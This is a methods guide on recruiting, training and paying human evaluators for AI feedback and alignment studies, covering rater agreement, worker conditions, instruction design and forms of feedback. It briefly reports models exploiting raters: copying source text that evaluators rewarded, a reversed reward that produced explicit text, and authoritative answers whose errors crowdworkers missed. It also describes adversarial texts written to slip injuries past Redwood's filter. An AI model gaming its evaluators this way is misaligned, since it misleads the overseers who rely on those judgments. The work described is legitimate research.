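GPQA, introduced by Rein and colleagues, directly compares experts with capable outsiders. Experts wrote its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search wouldn't easily answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts got 34% right, despite unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes spent. People who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant fields got 65% right, or 74% after an adjustment for problems the experts identified in retrospect.

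Guessing alone would give 25%. If people know a share k of the answers and guess at random on the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

By this estimate, the non-experts knew or found the answers to 12% of the questions and the experts to 53%, or 65% with the adjusted figure. Half an hour of searching did not make up for the non-experts' lack of training in the field.

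But the experts were still wrong on 35% of the questions, or 26% after the adjustment, so an experimenter shouldn't treat one expert's verdict as ground truth. GPQA Diamond, a stricter subset of 198 questions, includes only those that two independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also means the subset can't be used to measure how reliable experts normally are.

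When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on its Diamond subset. Later models score much higher, so researchers should test both the experts and the model before assuming that the experts know more.

### Expert graders in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with professionals on realistic work, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs. OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations to write the tasks. Each needed at least four years of experience, and the average was 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants to contribute to the full set of 1,320 tasks.

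At first, researchers reviewed every task by hand to find contributors who did consistently good work. They trained those people to review others' tasks, and the best reviewers then found and mentored more reviewers. This is a sensible way to build an expert pool, because a strong CV doesn't prove that someone can write a clear task.

OpenAI brought in additional experts from each occupation to grade work on 220 of the tasks. They saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and ranked the work from best to worst. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main results use three outputs per model for each task and three graders per output, or 1,980 comparisons for each model. At one hour each, those comparisons would take one person close to a year of full-time work.

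With these precautions, the graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. The measure gives full credit when two graders make the same choice, half credit when one picks a winner and the other calls a tie, and no credit when they pick opposite winners. Two graders who picked winners at random would score 50%. An automated grader reached 66% agreement with the experts but did worse on outputs from capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to rate answers like their own more highly.

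The experts agreed most about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Expert agreement will therefore probably fall as models improve, which is when researchers most need it. The grading was only partly blind, because OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style of the work, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

### When experts disagree

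Expert agreement can be much lower than in GDPval. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated items on a five-point scale, and the average rank correlation between pairs of experts was 0.158. A correlation of 1 would mean that two experts put the items in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship between their orderings.

If the disagreement is mostly random, a large panel can still give a stable result. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of n raters is

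n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between two individual raters. With 16 raters and r = 0.158, this gives 0.75, which is the expected correlation with the average of another similar panel. Sixteen experts per item is far more than most studies can afford.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health professionals disagreed widely when rating AI answers, despite having similar training and following the same instructions. Their reliability was only 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. Disagreement was concentrated on the items about suicide and self-harm. Raters also differed in consistent directions, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the experts explained coherent but different clinical philosophies, which led them to rate the same answer differently. Averaging doesn't solve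 this problem, because the average of two experts' ratings may be a score that neither would defend.

Narrower criteria can help evaluators agree. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, reports agreement between experts of 0.80 on how much a response soothed the user and 0.69 on how much it reframed the problem. These are kappa values, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was small, so the estimates are very uncertain, with a range of 0.39 to 0.85 for reframing. A narrow question also doesn't guarantee agreement. For the three experts in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), median reliability was 0.53 for empathy and only 0.28 for fluency.

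Researchers can cheaply check whether experts agree by having at least three of them judge the same few dozen items before paying for the full set. If one expert is always stricter than the others, it's worth asking why before hiring more.

### How much work collection takes

In 2022, two recent graduates interviewed about 15 alignment researchers to find out whether the field needed a new company to supply human data. They decided against starting one. Collecting data took researchers a lot of time, but the interviewees mostly blamed this on the difficulty of working with people, and those who had used Surge AI were generally satisfied.

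One person at OpenAI estimated that about 60% of the WebGPT team's effort went into data collection. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 trained on contractors' example answers and comparisons to search the web and write long answers to questions. The estimate covers only one project, but it suggests that a week may be too short for this part of a study.

OpenAI's researchers also had trouble getting highly competent crowdworkers for consistent amounts of time, and a very small fraction of the workers often produced a large majority of the data. This makes the effective number of contributors much smaller than the headcount. Suppose 50 people contribute to a dataset, but five of them provide 80% of the comparisons in equal shares, and the other 45 split the rest equally. A common way to calculate the effective number is to square each person's share, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total,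 which here gives about eight. A reward model trained on this dataset would mostly learn the preferences of five people. Researchers can limit how much each person contributes, though the most productive workers may also be the ones who understand the task best.

In most of the projects, researchers had to look at what the workers produced, revise the task and try again, often several times. One team spent a month screening raters, writing quality-check examples and adjusting instructions. Another researcher found that explaining an idea reliably was often more work than doing the task alone. Researchers learn what they want to measure from these rounds, so an outside company can't take over all of the work.

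Some projects never started because suitable evaluators cost too much. One researcher gave the example of feedback on code quality, which would have required software engineers. The researcher also said the team would pay about three times its current rate for much better feedback.

### The supply of experts since 2022

In 2022, Surge AI could provide programmers but reportedly had no real pool of people with medical training. Specialist recruitment has since become a large business. Mercor, a company that finds professionals to produce training data, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. It sought astronomers, psychologists, lawyers and poets, among others. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, put Mercor's payments to professionals at over $1.5 million a day. By 2026, Mercor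 said it was paying over $4 million a day, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*.

Experts are easier to find now, but they aren't cheap. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that demand from AI laboratories is three to four times what the company can supply. He has a commercial reason to say so, but the advertised rates are consistent with his claim. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers.

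Researchers without a lab's budget can also find specialists on platforms for paid studies. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform. In an advertisement for lawyers, Prolific offers a 10-to-15-minute test and says researchers tend to pay up to $150 an hour. The test is much less thorough than OpenAI's vetting for GDPval, so researchers whose study depends on expertise should add their own screening questions.

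The budget should also include the platform's fee. Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, an investment research report, puts Prolific's fee at 33% to 43% on top of what participants earn. If each of the 290 judgments from the earlier sample-size example took an hour, a group of experts paid $100 an hour would cost $29,000 before the fee and around $40,000 with it. A group of non-experts paid $20 an hour would cost about $8,000 with the fee. A study with two expert groups, or with several judgments per person, would cost more.

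### Pay, contracts and consent

Pay varies widely. Dagens PS gives Mercor's average as $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. It also reports an advertisement offering Swedish-speaking annotators at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. Other workers complained of unpaid tests and interviews that didn't lead to work. One said that a company had accused them of cheating, which they denied, and closed their account without paying for $3,000 of work.

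A report by The Verge and New York Magazine describes the contracts from a worker's side. In the Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a writer under the pseudonym Katya agrees to a background check and monitoring software to get work through Mercor. Managers don't tell her whose AI she is training or why. She likes the work and thinks the pay is good, but the project stops after two days, and a supervisor later announces that it has been cancelled. Her next job offer comes 45 minutes before an online introduction on a Sunday evening, and she then works until she has to sleep.

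Conditions like these are unfair to workers, and they probably also harm the data. Tired people make more mistakes, and people who fear losing their jobs have a reason not to say when an instruction makes no sense. Most of the workers in the report asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

Mercor told Mint that its time-tracking software helps to ensure that contractors don't use AI to critique the AI, which some had done. An experiment can't measure human oversight if the evaluators hand their work to a chatbot. But the software is intrusive, and researchers can reduce the temptation to use AI by paying for the time a task takes and by asking for brief reasons for each judgment, which they can discuss with the evaluator.

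Fair pay doesn't guarantee accuracy. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a bonus for correct answers had no detectable effect on accuracy. The main reason to pay evaluators fairly is that researchers owe it to them. Fair pay also helps keep good evaluators for the whole project.

Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their contractors anonymously about the work. Of the 19 who replied, 17 agreed that the pay was fair, and all 19 were glad to have done the task. These are good results, but about half the team didn't answer.

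None of the five published questions was about distress, although the work involved unpleasant text. In the InstructGPT data, 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts, or roughly 2,300, are labelled sensitive, and each had four to nine outputs to read. For a separate test of toxicity, the researchers deliberately used a larger share of highly toxic prompts than usual. Their screening measured how well candidates recognised such material, but not how well they would cope with reading it for weeks.

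To give informed consent, evaluators need to know what kind of material they will see, what the research is for, who will use their judgments, and what any monitoring software records. They should be able to skip an item or leave without losing pay they have already earned. In an oversight experiment, researchers can't reveal in advance which answers are false, but they can warn participants that some will be and give the correct answers afterwards. These steps matter most if a persuasive model has just argued for something false about medicine or the law.

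Giving evaluators the right to skip items can bias the results. If the people a hateful text targets are the most likely to skip it, the remaining judgments will come from people it bothers less. Researchers should record how often evaluators skip each kind of item and should not treat the missing judgments as random.

### Experts or a representative sample?

OpenAI kept its team of contractors for InstructGPT small and full-time so that researchers could stay in close contact with them. A team this small left many groups of people unrepresented. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree. About 96% of the prompts were in English.

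Even a random pool of 40 people would represent small groups badly. If a group makes up 5% of the population, there is a 13% chance (0.95 to the power of 40) that the pool includes none of its members. On average it would include two, too few to show the range of opinion within the group. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 50. To save money, OpenAI also had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the data couldn't show where people disagreed.

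A representative sample is the wrong choice for factual questions. Whether two drugs interact doesn't depend on public opinion, and GPQA shows how little intelligent outsiders may be able to contribute. A majority vote of its non-experts would have been wrong on every question in the Diamond subset, which includes only questions that most of them missed. For questions like these, it makes sense to hire specialists, as OpenAI did with physicians for HealthBench, its test of AI answers about health.

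When the question concerns values, experts have a weaker claim to decide than the people who will live with the answers. A lawyer can explain what the law permits, but has no special authority on how blunt a chatbot should be or how it should handle a political joke. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that their contractors, their customers or they themselves are the right source of preferences. They suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when a text disproportionately affects that group. A representative sample alone wouldn't do this, since the majority would outvote the minority.

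There are also good objections to leaving value judgments to a representative sample. Researchers first have to decide whether it should represent a model's users, a country's citizens or the people the model affects. Participants may express a quick preference that they would change if they knew more. An average can also hide that two groups want opposite things. Ouyang and colleagues think it is impossible to train one system that fits everyone's preferences, and propose models that different groups could adapt, though they add that such models might still affect people outside the group.

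Many real judgments mix facts and values. When someone tells a chatbot about thoughts of self-harm, whether a reply is likely to increase the danger is a hard factual question, but how far the chatbot should respect the person's wish to be left alone is partly a question of values. The mental-health experts disagreed most on cases like this, so their training evidently didn't settle how to judge them.

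Researchers can ask the two questions separately. Clinicians could mark false or dangerous statements, and a broader sample, including people who have experienced such crises, could then choose among the remaining replies. The researchers would report the broader sample's choices by group as well as on average. This costs more than collecting a single rating, and the experts still influence the value judgments, because someone has to decide how much risk makes a reply dangerous.

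## Writing instructions and training evaluators

Clinicians who mark dangerous replies need to know how much risk counts as dangerous. If the researchers don't tell them, each clinician will choose a threshold, and the thresholds will differ.

This happens even with words that seem clear. *Human eval* (Reiter, 2024) describes a workshop where research teams had repeated published evaluations with new evaluators. One original study tested a system that defined scientific terms, and for "etchplain" it produced "see etchplain". That is useless as a definition, but the evaluators disagreed about whether it was fluent. They had seen a few examples of how to rate fluency, but none like this. In another study, evaluators counted redundancies, and nobody had told them whether a repeated phrase such as "low price range" counted as one, two or three. Their counts were very different from the original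 ones.

When a clearer definition doesn't solve the problem, it's probably better to replace the question with a narrower one. One team at the workshop defined fluency more clearly for its evaluators, and it made little difference.

### From the first labels to full collection

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI prepared evaluators to compare summaries. The procedure below is based on OpenAI's, with some additions.

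1. The researchers label a few dozen items themselves, without conferring.
2. They discuss the items they disagreed on and write down the reason for each disagreement. One person may have made a slip, two people may have read a word differently, or they may have different views about what matters most.
3. They draft instructions that settle the disagreements likely to come up again. Each rule needs borderline examples, including one that just qualifies and one that just fails.
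4. A few evaluators try the task and give a short reason for each judgment.
5. The researchers read the reasons, including those for judgments they agree with. An evaluator may have chosen the better summary only because it was longer.
6. They revise the instructions and repeat the trial with new items until evaluators stop raising new problems.
7. They begin full collection, and change the instructions only between batches so that they know which version produced which judgments.

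The pilot's main purpose is to find misunderstandings, because it is too small to measure agreement precisely. If an evaluator agrees with the researchers on 75% of 50 items, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 63% to 87%. The early evaluators' questions are also useful, and OpenAI compiled a list of answers to them for the people it hired later. Its instructions for judging summaries of Reddit posts included a table of Reddit slang.

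Most projects in the 2022 interviews needed several rounds of revision. Researchers who are short on time can easily skip reading evaluators' reasons, but this step is the most likely to reveal that evaluators are answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

### Evaluators who rewarded copying

OpenAI had run into this problem a year earlier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), evaluators hired through Scale AI read a Reddit post or a news article and chose the best of four summaries. For each kind of text, the researchers used 60,000 of these judgments to train a version of GPT-2, an early language model.

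The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Evaluators nevertheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They also preferred the output of a simple program that repeated the first three sentences of the source, choosing it over the human-written summaries for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles.

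The written instructions were very short and didn't mention copying. They described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points, and understandable on its own. They described a bad summary as one containing information that wasn't in the source or, for news, quotations that didn't appear there word for word. The researchers also supplied about 100 example comparisons.

An evaluator who followed these instructions carefully could easily end up rewarding copied text, because a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model was accurate in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries, while a model trained on human-written summaries was accurate in only 8 and 19. Copying was the safest way to meet the written standard until models could paraphrase without making things up.

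Ziegler and colleagues didn't think this explained why evaluators so often rejected summaries written by people. They suspected that some evaluators mainly checked whether the text was copied, which is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful. They summed up the problem by saying that the evaluators had measured a different kind of quality from the one the researchers wanted the model to learn.

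Quality control did not detect this. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers and tested everyone else on items where that group agreed, so a shortcut common within the group could have passed as the correct answer. The researchers also collected judgments continuously during training, so by the time they identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's judgments.

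### Close contact, training and monitoring

For the next project, OpenAI collected judgments in large batches and retrained its models between batches. This gave the researchers time to find problems before a bad batch affected training. They also built their own website for the task and stayed in much closer contact with the evaluators.

OpenAI gave new evaluators paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid evaluators by the hour, which reduced the incentive to rush. Evaluators could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours, and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher by video.

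The website also changed the order of the work by having evaluators write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might not notice. It probably also made the copying shortcut less attractive, since evaluators had to understand the summary before they could compare it with the source.

Throughout the project, the researchers drew between 10% and 20% of each evaluator's questions from a shared pool, so they could compare evaluators with one another and show them where they disagreed. Most batches also included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from an unchanging model. Evaluators' preference between the two stayed roughly constant, which suggests that their standards didn't drift.

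The table shows how often people agreed about summaries of Reddit posts in the two projects. Raw percentages aren't comparable, because two people who choose at random agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. The figures in brackets correct for this by giving the improvement over chance as a share of the maximum possible improvement, (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

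| Who agreed with whom | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% (0) | 50% (0) |
| A researcher and an evaluator | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Two researchers | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |
| Two evaluators | 46% (0.28) | 72% (0.44) |

The 2019 paper is inconsistent about the second row. Its main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and evaluators, but an appendix table gives 38% and lists 46% as the agreement between two evaluators. The conclusion is the same with either figure, since even 46% is only 0.28 after the correction.

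Agreement among researchers hardly changed after the correction, which suggests that the judgments were about as hard in both projects. Agreement between researchers and evaluators roughly tripled, becoming at least as high as agreement among researchers. However, OpenAI changed many things at once, including the models that wrote the summaries, so we can't tell how much the training contributed. Some of the improvement must also have come from selection, because the researchers dismissed the lowest performers and kept people who agreed with them.

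There is better evidence that evaluators had stopped simply rewarding copied text. In 2019, copying the opening of a Reddit post had won almost every time, but in 2020, programs that copied from the source did badly on these posts. On news articles, evaluators still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, but this time Stiennon and colleagues checked the comparisons themselves and generally agreed. So part of what looked like bad judgment in 2019 may have been a fair judgment of poor reference summaries. Researchers should look at the items before blaming the evaluators for a surprising result.

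Close contact is also useful when the software fails. During the 2019 project, a bug reversed the reward while the researchers were asleep. The instructions had told evaluators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce nothing else, and nobody stopped the training before it finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving every evaluator a way to halt training, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

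### Deciding what matters most

One output is often better in one way and worse in another. If the instructions only list the qualities of a good answer, each evaluator has to decide how to weigh them.

OpenAI's 2020 instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. OpenAI told evaluators that there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another and that they would learn this through practice and feedback. Conciseness was fifth, and the trained models learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced evaluators' preference for the model's summaries over human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to around 65%. The order of the list may have contributed to the longer summaries, though people could also have favoured them without any instructions.

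*Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) recommends judging summaries on four separate criteria: condensation, accuracy, coverage and fluency. It also mentions the option of asking how good a summary is for its length. Either approach would force researchers to decide in advance how much they value brevity, rather than leaving that to the evaluators.

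The right priorities can also depend on how researchers will use the judgments. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when comparing outputs for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Suppose a user asks for a biography of an obscure chemist. One output gives a full life story with invented details, and the other gives two correct sentences and says that little is known. An evaluator who puts helpfulness first might choose the invented biography, especially if the errors are hard to spot, while one who puts truthfulness first should choose the short answer.

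It makes sense for a final evaluation to measure what the developers care about most. But the reward model had learned from judgments made under the other set of priorities, so a poor result on truthfulness could have reflected the training instructions rather than a failure of the method. InstructGPT did fairly well, making things up 21% of the time on tasks where it was supposed to use only information in the prompt, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Researchers who change priorities between training and testing should have the same evaluators judge some outputs under both sets of instructions. Otherwise they can't tell how much the change affected the result.

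### What counts as an injury?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a task so simple that non-experts could do it almost perfectly. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), labelers read three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and a fourth sentence that continued it. They then answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to whether the fourth sentence introduced an injury.

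Even this required a definition with several parts:

- Labelers had to follow the most natural reading of the text.
- The injury had to be new and affect a living person or animal, or the fourth sentence had to reveal that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed.
- It had to have started by the end of the sentence.
- It had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.
- Illness and death counted as injuries.

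Some invented examples show why these details matter. If a man falls from a roof and the sentence ends before he lands, the answer is no, because the injury hasn't started. Labelers also have to decide whether a guard knocked to the ground would naturally be bruised, whether a wounded knight's fainting makes his wound worse than expected, and whether vampires, which are common in fan fiction, count as living people. Redwood gave everyone a longer document with edge cases and examples.

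Researchers also have to decide how to treat labelers' uncertainty and disagreement. Redwood wanted its filter to miss as few injuries as possible, so it treated "Unsure" as "Yes" in training. When labelers disagreed and no staff member had judged the text, it used the majority answer and broke ties in favor of the answer that assumed more injury. If the filter had been meant to avoid blocking harmless text, it would have made sense to treat "Unsure" as "No" and break ties the other way.

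Two labelers judged every text in the test set. They disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary texts, but on 10.2% of texts that people had written to get injuries past the filter. The rate for ordinary texts was low partly because only about 2.4% of them contained injuries. A labeler who answered "No" to every ordinary text would have disagreed with a perfect labeler about 2.4% of the time. The 391 disagreements on ordinary texts were about one for every six texts that contained injuries. When a category is rare, researchers should compare the number of disagreements with the number of positive cases, and should write their borderline examples with the difficult texts in mind.

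### Practice and calibration

A comprehension check tests whether evaluators have understood the instructions before their judgments count. Redwood's labelers had to match the staff's answers on ten texts. Such a check works best when the correct answers are clear. If labelers must match all ten answers at the first attempt, someone who agrees with the staff on 95% of such texts has only a 60% chance of passing.

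Hagendorff and Fabi suggest using practice ratings to both train and test evaluators. Evaluators would rate deliberately tricky summaries, such as wordy, biased or copied ones, and receive feedback after each. They could begin the real work once they had rated at least ten summaries within one point of the experts on a six-point scale. The instructions would be precise but short enough to remember. The paper doesn't test these proposals. The pass rule needs a limit on failures, because if the experts use all six ratings equally often, someone who rates at random will be within one point 44% of the time and will pass after about 23 attempts.

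In a calibration session, evaluators judge the same items separately, then compare their answers. Ariel and Laban used one in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) to prepare for scoring more than 4,000 AI replies to invented requests for advice. The two researchers calibrated on 10 shared replies, then worked independently in batches of 20 or fewer. They discussed a reply again only if their scores differed by two points or more on a four-point scale, and they had to explain extreme scores in writing.

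Discussion can produce agreement without improving anyone's judgment. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on summaries they had discussed, compared with 73% in the main measurement. Hagendorff and Fabi advise caution about the higher figure because people in groups tend to conform. A junior researcher may defer to a senior one, for example. It's better to save everyone's original answers, hold the discussion, and then have each person judge new items alone. If they agree more on the new items, they have learned a shared rule.

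### Months of training for video captions

Training takes longest when evaluators need a new vocabulary. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, wanted captions for short videos that described details from the people in a scene to the movement of the camera. They spent a year working with more than 100 filmmakers, game designers and other professionals on a specification with about 200 defined terms. The difficult cases included left and right, since a person who faces the camera and moves to their own left moves toward the right side of the frame.

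A model drafted each caption, a trained annotator wrote a critique of its mistakes, and the model used the critique to revise the caption. Annotators repeated this until they were satisfied. Crowdworkers given only a one-line instruction wrote about 110 words per video, compared with about 400 in the project's final captions, and often misused technical terms. One described a building as a circular tower because a fisheye lens had bent its straight edges.

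In Cen and colleagues' video-captioning project, new annotators typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on the project's exams. Of more than 600 applicants, about 20 went on to write captions, and about eight of those became reviewers. Before starting, captioners practised on 100 reference captions and compared their critiques with expert ones. Cen and colleagues say training was their largest expense and the main reason they limited the first release to about 4,000 videos. At the base rate, captioning that many videos would have cost only about $12,000 before review.

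The project linked pay to accuracy:

- Annotators earned $30 for a set of 10 videos, plus $5 if every task in the set was at least 90% accurate. They lost $5 to $15 if accuracy on any task fell to 70% or below.
- Reviewers checked the work and corrected mistakes. They earned $15 for a set with almost no errors and up to $35 for a very poor one.
- Annotators could see the corrections and appeal to the project's managers, who also checked the reviewers' work at random. A reviewer with three serious failures faced suspension.
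- Annotators could become reviewers after three consecutive sets with 80% to 90% accuracy, if they also completed at least one set a day.

Extra pay for correcting poor work compensates reviewers for their time, but it also gives them a reason to find fault in unclear cases, at the annotator's expense. Appeals and random checks are therefore essential. The rates also look low for people who had just spent months in training. Each video took about 15 minutes on average, so $30 for ten is $12 an hour, or $14 with the bonus.

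A second round of review seems to have improved the data. Models trained on reviewed critiques could tell a corrected caption from its faulty draft 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for models trained on critiques from before the review. But the test captions had gone through the same review, so some of this gain may come from learning the reviewers' conventions.

### Do instructions just spread the researchers' opinions?

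If researchers write the rules, train people to follow them and dismiss those who disagree, high agreement may only mean that the evaluators have learned what the researchers think. The projects in this section partly support this objection. Stiennon and colleagues define a good summary by their own judgment and say they hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. Ouyang and colleagues write that their method aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. In the video project, the best annotators rated the final captions 5 out of 5 in every category, but those annotators had learned the specification that the captions followed.

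For many tasks, this is what the researchers need. Redwood needed labelers to apply one definition of injury consistently so that it could measure how often the filter failed. It wasn't asking what people in general consider an injury. Anyone can read the definition and propose another if they think it is wrong.

Vague instructions don't make evaluators more independent in any useful sense. The evaluators in 2019 had plenty of freedom, and some apparently used it to check for copied sentences. A reward model would learn that habit as readily as a considered opinion, and outsiders would find the habit much harder to notice and criticise.

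Ariel and Laban partially tested whether instructions work for people who didn't write them. They wanted to identify replies that offer comfort in place of the practical help a user asked for. In their rubric, they instruct raters to imagine deleting every purely supportive sentence and then judge whether a complete reply remains. The researchers point out that two people who wrote a rubric together are almost bound to agree, so they hired two outside raters through Prolific to score 191 replies. On how far comfort had displaced help, the outside raters' average scores agreed with the researchers' at a kappa of 0.82, weighted so that larger disagreements count more.

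Agreement between raters and researchers shows that other people can apply the guide, but it doesn't show that the guide is right, because raters who had absorbed the researchers' opinions from it would also agree with them. To check the guide itself, researchers need judgments from people who haven't read it. They could give one group the full guide and another only a plain question, such as which reply they would rather receive, and examine where the groups differ. If the second group misses factual errors or misunderstands a term, the guide is helping raters avoid mistakes. If the second group understands both replies and simply prefers the other one, the guide is imposing a preference.

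The objection is therefore largely correct on questions of value. If the purpose is to learn what people want, instructions shouldn't dictate the verdict, though they can still define terms, explain the facts and require evaluators to read everything before deciding. Reiter suggests recording the whole distribution of opinions when people disagree for good reasons. Researchers who want to know how blunt a chatbot should be could explain what the user asked and what each reply leaves out, let evaluators choose, and keep every answer, including those they disagree with.

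## Choosing the form of the feedback

Asking evaluators to pick the reply they prefer is the simplest way to collect a judgment, but it doesn't show how good either reply is or what was wrong with the one they rejected. Researchers can ask for more detail, but each item then usually takes longer.

| Form | What researchers learn | Time | What it hides | How it becomes a training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
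| Comparison | Which output is better | Short, after reading both | Whether either output is good, and why one won | A reward model learns to predict the choices |
| Rating | Roughly how good an output is | Short | The reasons, and how strict the evaluator is | A reward model predicts the number, or researchers turn ratings into comparisons |
| Rubric | Which criteria an output meets | Long, since someone must write the criteria and check each one | Anything the criteria leave out | The reward is the weighted share of criteria met |
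| Single rule | Whether an output breaks one rule | Short for one rule, long for many | All other qualities | A model learns to estimate the chance of a violation |
| Marked passage | Where a fault is | Long, since the evaluator must find each fault | What the output should have included | Each passage gets its own reward |
| Written criticism | What is wrong and how to fix it | Usually the longest | Faults the writer didn't notice or mention | A model trains on the corrected output |
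| Stated confidence | How sure the evaluator is | A few extra seconds | Whether the confidence is justified | The reward model aims for that probability instead of certainty |

### Comparisons and ratings

Comparisons cancel out differences in strictness. Suppose a strict evaluator would rate two answers 2 and 3 out of 5, and a lenient one would rate them 4 and 5. Both prefer the second answer. But if the lenient evaluator rates only the first answer and the strict one rates only the second, the worse answer gets a 4 and the better one a 3.

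Unlike comparisons, ratings can show that neither answer is acceptable. If two answers both recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, one of them still wins the comparison, and a reward model that learns only the difference between them doesn't learn that both are bad. To address this problem in Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot, DeepMind's team let evaluators report that all the options were poor and trained the reward model to score such options below zero.

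Researchers can get some of the benefits of both ratings and comparisons by showing people two outputs side by side and having them rate each one. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did this because an earlier study had found that evaluators agreed most when they rated several outputs for the same request together. Researchers can then convert the ratings into comparisons, but this discards the size of the difference and leaves some ties. If ratings were independent and spread evenly over a five-point scale, one pair in five would tie.

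### What a single score leaves out

Hosking and his co-authors studied which faults lower an overall rating. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts, mostly written by AI models, from 1 to 5 by their own standards. A second group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error reduced the rating. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects, so a model that makes things up could still get good ratings.

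This result may be partly due to unreliable error checks. The second group agreed less about factual errors (0.64 after correction for chance) than about refusals (0.94), and a regression tends to underestimate the effect of anything measured unreliably. The raters may therefore have cared about facts more than the result suggests. Either way, an overall rating is a poor measure of whether an answer is true.

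In a second experiment, the models had hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
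| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, which contained the most by the researchers' count. The researchers' figures are rough because their sample included only about 60 responses in each of three writing styles. But the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to blame on the sample size.

The crowdworkers probably didn't have time to check the facts. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of responses, and the median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, workers had to rate both responses and check them for seven kinds of error. The researchers told them to use Google or Wikipedia, but three minutes is too short to look up many claims. Rating a pair without checking for errors paid half as much and took less than a minute and a half.

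Asking about each fault separately doesn't guarantee that workers will judge each one independently. As a test, the researchers sometimes showed workers a response to a different request. Workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though an off-topic answer can be true. They seem to have decided that the response was bad and then marked other faults to fit that judgment.

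### One rule at a time

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) split good behaviour for their chatbot, Sparrow, into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." Evaluators had two tasks. In one, they chose the best of several replies. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then reported whether it had.

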